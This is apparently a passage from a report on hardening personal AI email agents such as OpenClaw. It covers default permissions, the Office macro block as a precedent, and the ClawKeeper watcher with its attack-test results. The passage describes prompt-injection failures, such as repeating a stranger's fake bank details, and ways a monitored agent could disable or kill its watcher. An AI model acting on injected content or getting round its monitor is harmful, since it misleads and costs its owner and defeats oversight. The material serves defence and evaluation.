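Suppose the owner applies all of this. The agent has its own user account, can reach only two services, can't delete permanently, stops after 50 messages in the trash, and needs approval to send. Several failures remain:

- It files a message from a doctor under newsletters, and the owner never reads it.
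- Its morning summary repeats a stranger's claim that a supplier has new bank details, and the owner pays the wrong person.
- It puts a private detail from one conversation into a draft for somebody else, and the owner approves the draft without noticing.
- It saves a false note about a sender and acts on it for months.

In each case the agent uses only the permissions it needs for its job, so no access rule can block the failure without also blocking normal work. The limits mainly protect against dramatic accidents and theft. An owner still has to check the folders and verify payment details through a separate channel.

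### What happened when Microsoft blocked macros

Most of these limits already exist, but an owner has to turn them on. Microsoft's experience with Office macros is good evidence that defaults matter. Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals had long used them to install malware. In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, but left it off by default. Most people saw a yellow warning with a button that enabled the macro, and criminals wrote documents that told the reader to click it.

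In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Windows attaches a hidden mark to these files. When Office finds the mark, it now shows a red warning without a button to enable the macro. Someone who needs the macro can still unblock the file in its properties or save it in a trusted folder.

The change began to reach users in the spring. Microsoft withdrew it in early July, citing feedback, and resumed it later that month with clearer instructions. Some organisations depended on macros for ordinary work, so the safer default disrupted them.

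The security company Proofpoint reported that malicious email campaigns using macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns using Windows shortcuts and container files, such as disk images, rose by nearly 175%. Much of the fall came before Microsoft's block had reached most users, as attackers adapted to the announcement. Microsoft was also disabling an older type of macro, so the fall can't be attributed to the block alone. Proofpoint counted campaigns rather than victims, so the figures don't show how many infections the block prevented.

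Attackers used disk images partly because Windows didn't pass the hidden mark on to the files inside them. Microsoft fixed this in November 2022, and some criminals switched to OneNote files. The group behind the Emotet malware kept using macros, but told its victims to copy the document into a trusted folder first.

The new default made a cheap and popular method much less attractive to attackers, though it didn't end attacks by email. It worked without millions of people having to change a setting, and overriding it took more than one click. A safer default for agents would probably have a similar effect. It would protect people who never read the security documentation, and attackers would look for methods it didn't block.

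### How OpenClaw's defaults changed in 2026

OpenClaw tightened some of its defaults quickly and left others alone:

| Default | Early 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Password or token for connections from the same computer | Not required | Required |
| Sandbox | Off | Off |
| Scanning of marketplace skills | None | All skills |

In January the agent trusted any connection that appeared to come from its own computer. Kaspersky explains that this was dangerous when an owner put another web server in front of the agent, because a badly configured server made strangers look like local users. A code change, *fix: remove unsupported gateway auth off option*, removed the option to run without a password from the setup program. SecureMolt's *OpenClaw*, a page on an unofficial site, reports that version 2026.1.29 then removed the unauthenticated mode altogether.

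In mid-March, Ying, Yang and colleagues still described local connections as exempt from strict checks. According to OpenClaw's notes (2026), a test version at the end of that month closed one remaining route by which programs on the same computer could connect without the token. By May, according to the documentation, the gateway rejected connections if no authentication was set up, and the setup program created a token automatically.

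Skill scanning also changed in a second step, when the March version began to block plugin installations if a built-in scan found a critical problem or failed to run. An owner can still force the installation with an option whose name begins with "dangerously".

In February, OpenClaw (2026) blocked a setting that let a sandbox share another container's network connection. But its documentation in May and September stated that sandboxing is off unless the owner turns it on, and that commands run on the owner's computer without approval prompts. OpenClaw calls the missing prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because it designs the product for one trusted person.

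That defence is reasonable for commands the owner asks for, but much weaker for an agent that reads strangers' email. The pattern in the table probably reflects how much each safeguard disrupts the owner's use of the agent. A token that the setup program creates automatically barely affects the owner, while a sandbox without network access breaks many of the tasks people install OpenClaw for.

OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) describes four permission levels for each session: read-only, guarded, workspace and full access. An owner could give an email agent less access than a coding agent on the same machine.

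### Whether owners received the new defaults

A safer default protects only people who install a version that includes it. The January release fixed a flaw that let a malicious link take over an agent, and owners had about five days to update before the first public description appeared on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. As noted earlier, most of the installations that scans had found were still running older versions. There seems to be no public count of the versions in use in autumn 2026. Frequent downloads suggest that many owners update, but they can't be used to work out how many installations remain out of date.

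Some changes also give owners a reason to delay updating. Users who ran the agent without a password most needed the January release's new rule, but they had to change their configuration before installing the release. Version 2.0 changed how the software stores its sessions, and *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises users to back up before upgrading.

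An agent can keep its old settings after an update. Existing sessions don't automatically get the permission levels introduced in version 2.0, and continue under the previous rules if no level has been chosen. An owner who set up the email agent in March may therefore still be running it with its original permissions, despite having installed every update since. The command `openclaw security audit` lists risky settings and takes little time to run after each update.

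### ClawKeeper as an added layer

Owners can also add protection that the framework doesn't include. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawKeeper*, built three layers for OpenClaw:

- A skill adds safety rules to the prompt and schedules regular checks. It depends on the model to follow the rules.
- A plugin inside OpenClaw looks for risky settings, logs what the agent does and detects changes to important files.
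- A watcher, which is a second OpenClaw agent, follows the first one's session and can stop it or make it ask the owner.

The watcher reacts to patterns as well as single commands. In one example it paused an agent that had made too many tool calls in one turn, and in another it stopped a run in which the user had told the agent to keep retrying a failed command. A limit on tool calls might interrupt a mass deletion like the one in Yue's inbox, but it would also interrupt a legitimate clean-up of 200 newsletters unless the owner raised it.

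Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks, 20 of each type, with GLM-5 as the model. Two people read the record of each run and judged whether the defence had blocked the threat without harming legitimate functions. For each type of attack, the table compares ClawKeeper with the best of seven other open-source tools.

| Attack | ClawKeeper | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% |
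| Leaks of passwords and private data | 85% | 70% |
| Use of rights the agent shouldn't have | 85% | 60% |
| Dangerous commands | 90% | 45% |
| Changes to configuration files | 90% | 65% |
| Weak settings | 85% | 65% |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% |

The people who built ClawKeeper also wrote the attacks and organised the scoring, so an independent test could easily give lower figures. The samples are also small. A score of 90% means 18 of 20 attacks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. None of the other tools covered more than three types of attack, and Liu and colleagues tested each one alone. The results therefore don't show whether a combination of existing tools would do as well, or which of ClawKeeper's layers contributed most to its scores.

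The ClawKeeper evaluation also reports no separate false-alarm rate, so an owner can't tell how often the tool would interrupt ordinary filing. Of the 140 attacks, 17 still got through. At that rate, a stranger who made ten independent attempts would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once.

The watcher is the most promising part because the first agent can't uninstall it as it could a skill. But the watcher gets its information from a plugin inside the first agent, so disabling that plugin could leave it with nothing to check. If both agents run under the same user account, the first might also be able to end the watcher's process. Separate accounts, and a rule that the first agent stops when it loses contact with the watcher, would make such interference harder. Running two agents also roughly doubles the load on the owner's computer.

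### If people turn the limits off

An obvious objection to all these limits is that owners remove the ones that get in their way. OpenClaw has a list of settings with "dangerously" in their names, and experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often than beginners do. Someone who has spent an evening struggling with a sandbox that blocks their calendar may well switch it off and leave it off.

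The objection is strongest against limits that interrupt daily work, such as prompts and sandboxes without network access, and weaker against those an owner rarely notices, such as an automatic token or a 30-day trash folder. The macro block suggests that a default can be valuable even when people can override it, as long as most have no reason to.

Online services can also enforce limits without the builder's cooperation. If a mail service issues no token that allows permanent deletion, no homebrew scaffold can use a token to delete mail permanently. The service could also limit how many messages a program may delete in an hour. Once built, this limit would cover even scripts whose authors don't know it exists. It would disrupt some legitimate programs, including backup tools that move thousands of messages at a time, so the service would need a way to approve exceptions.

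Owners can get around the limits on an access token by giving the agent their own password or a browser in which they are already logged in. OpenClaw can control a browser, and the mail service may then be unable to tell the agent from its owner. Only rules that apply to everyone would still work. For example, the service could keep deleted mail in the trash for a few days before anyone can erase it. This would protect the inbox from an agent in a browser, but it would also delay people who want to erase something sensitive immediately.
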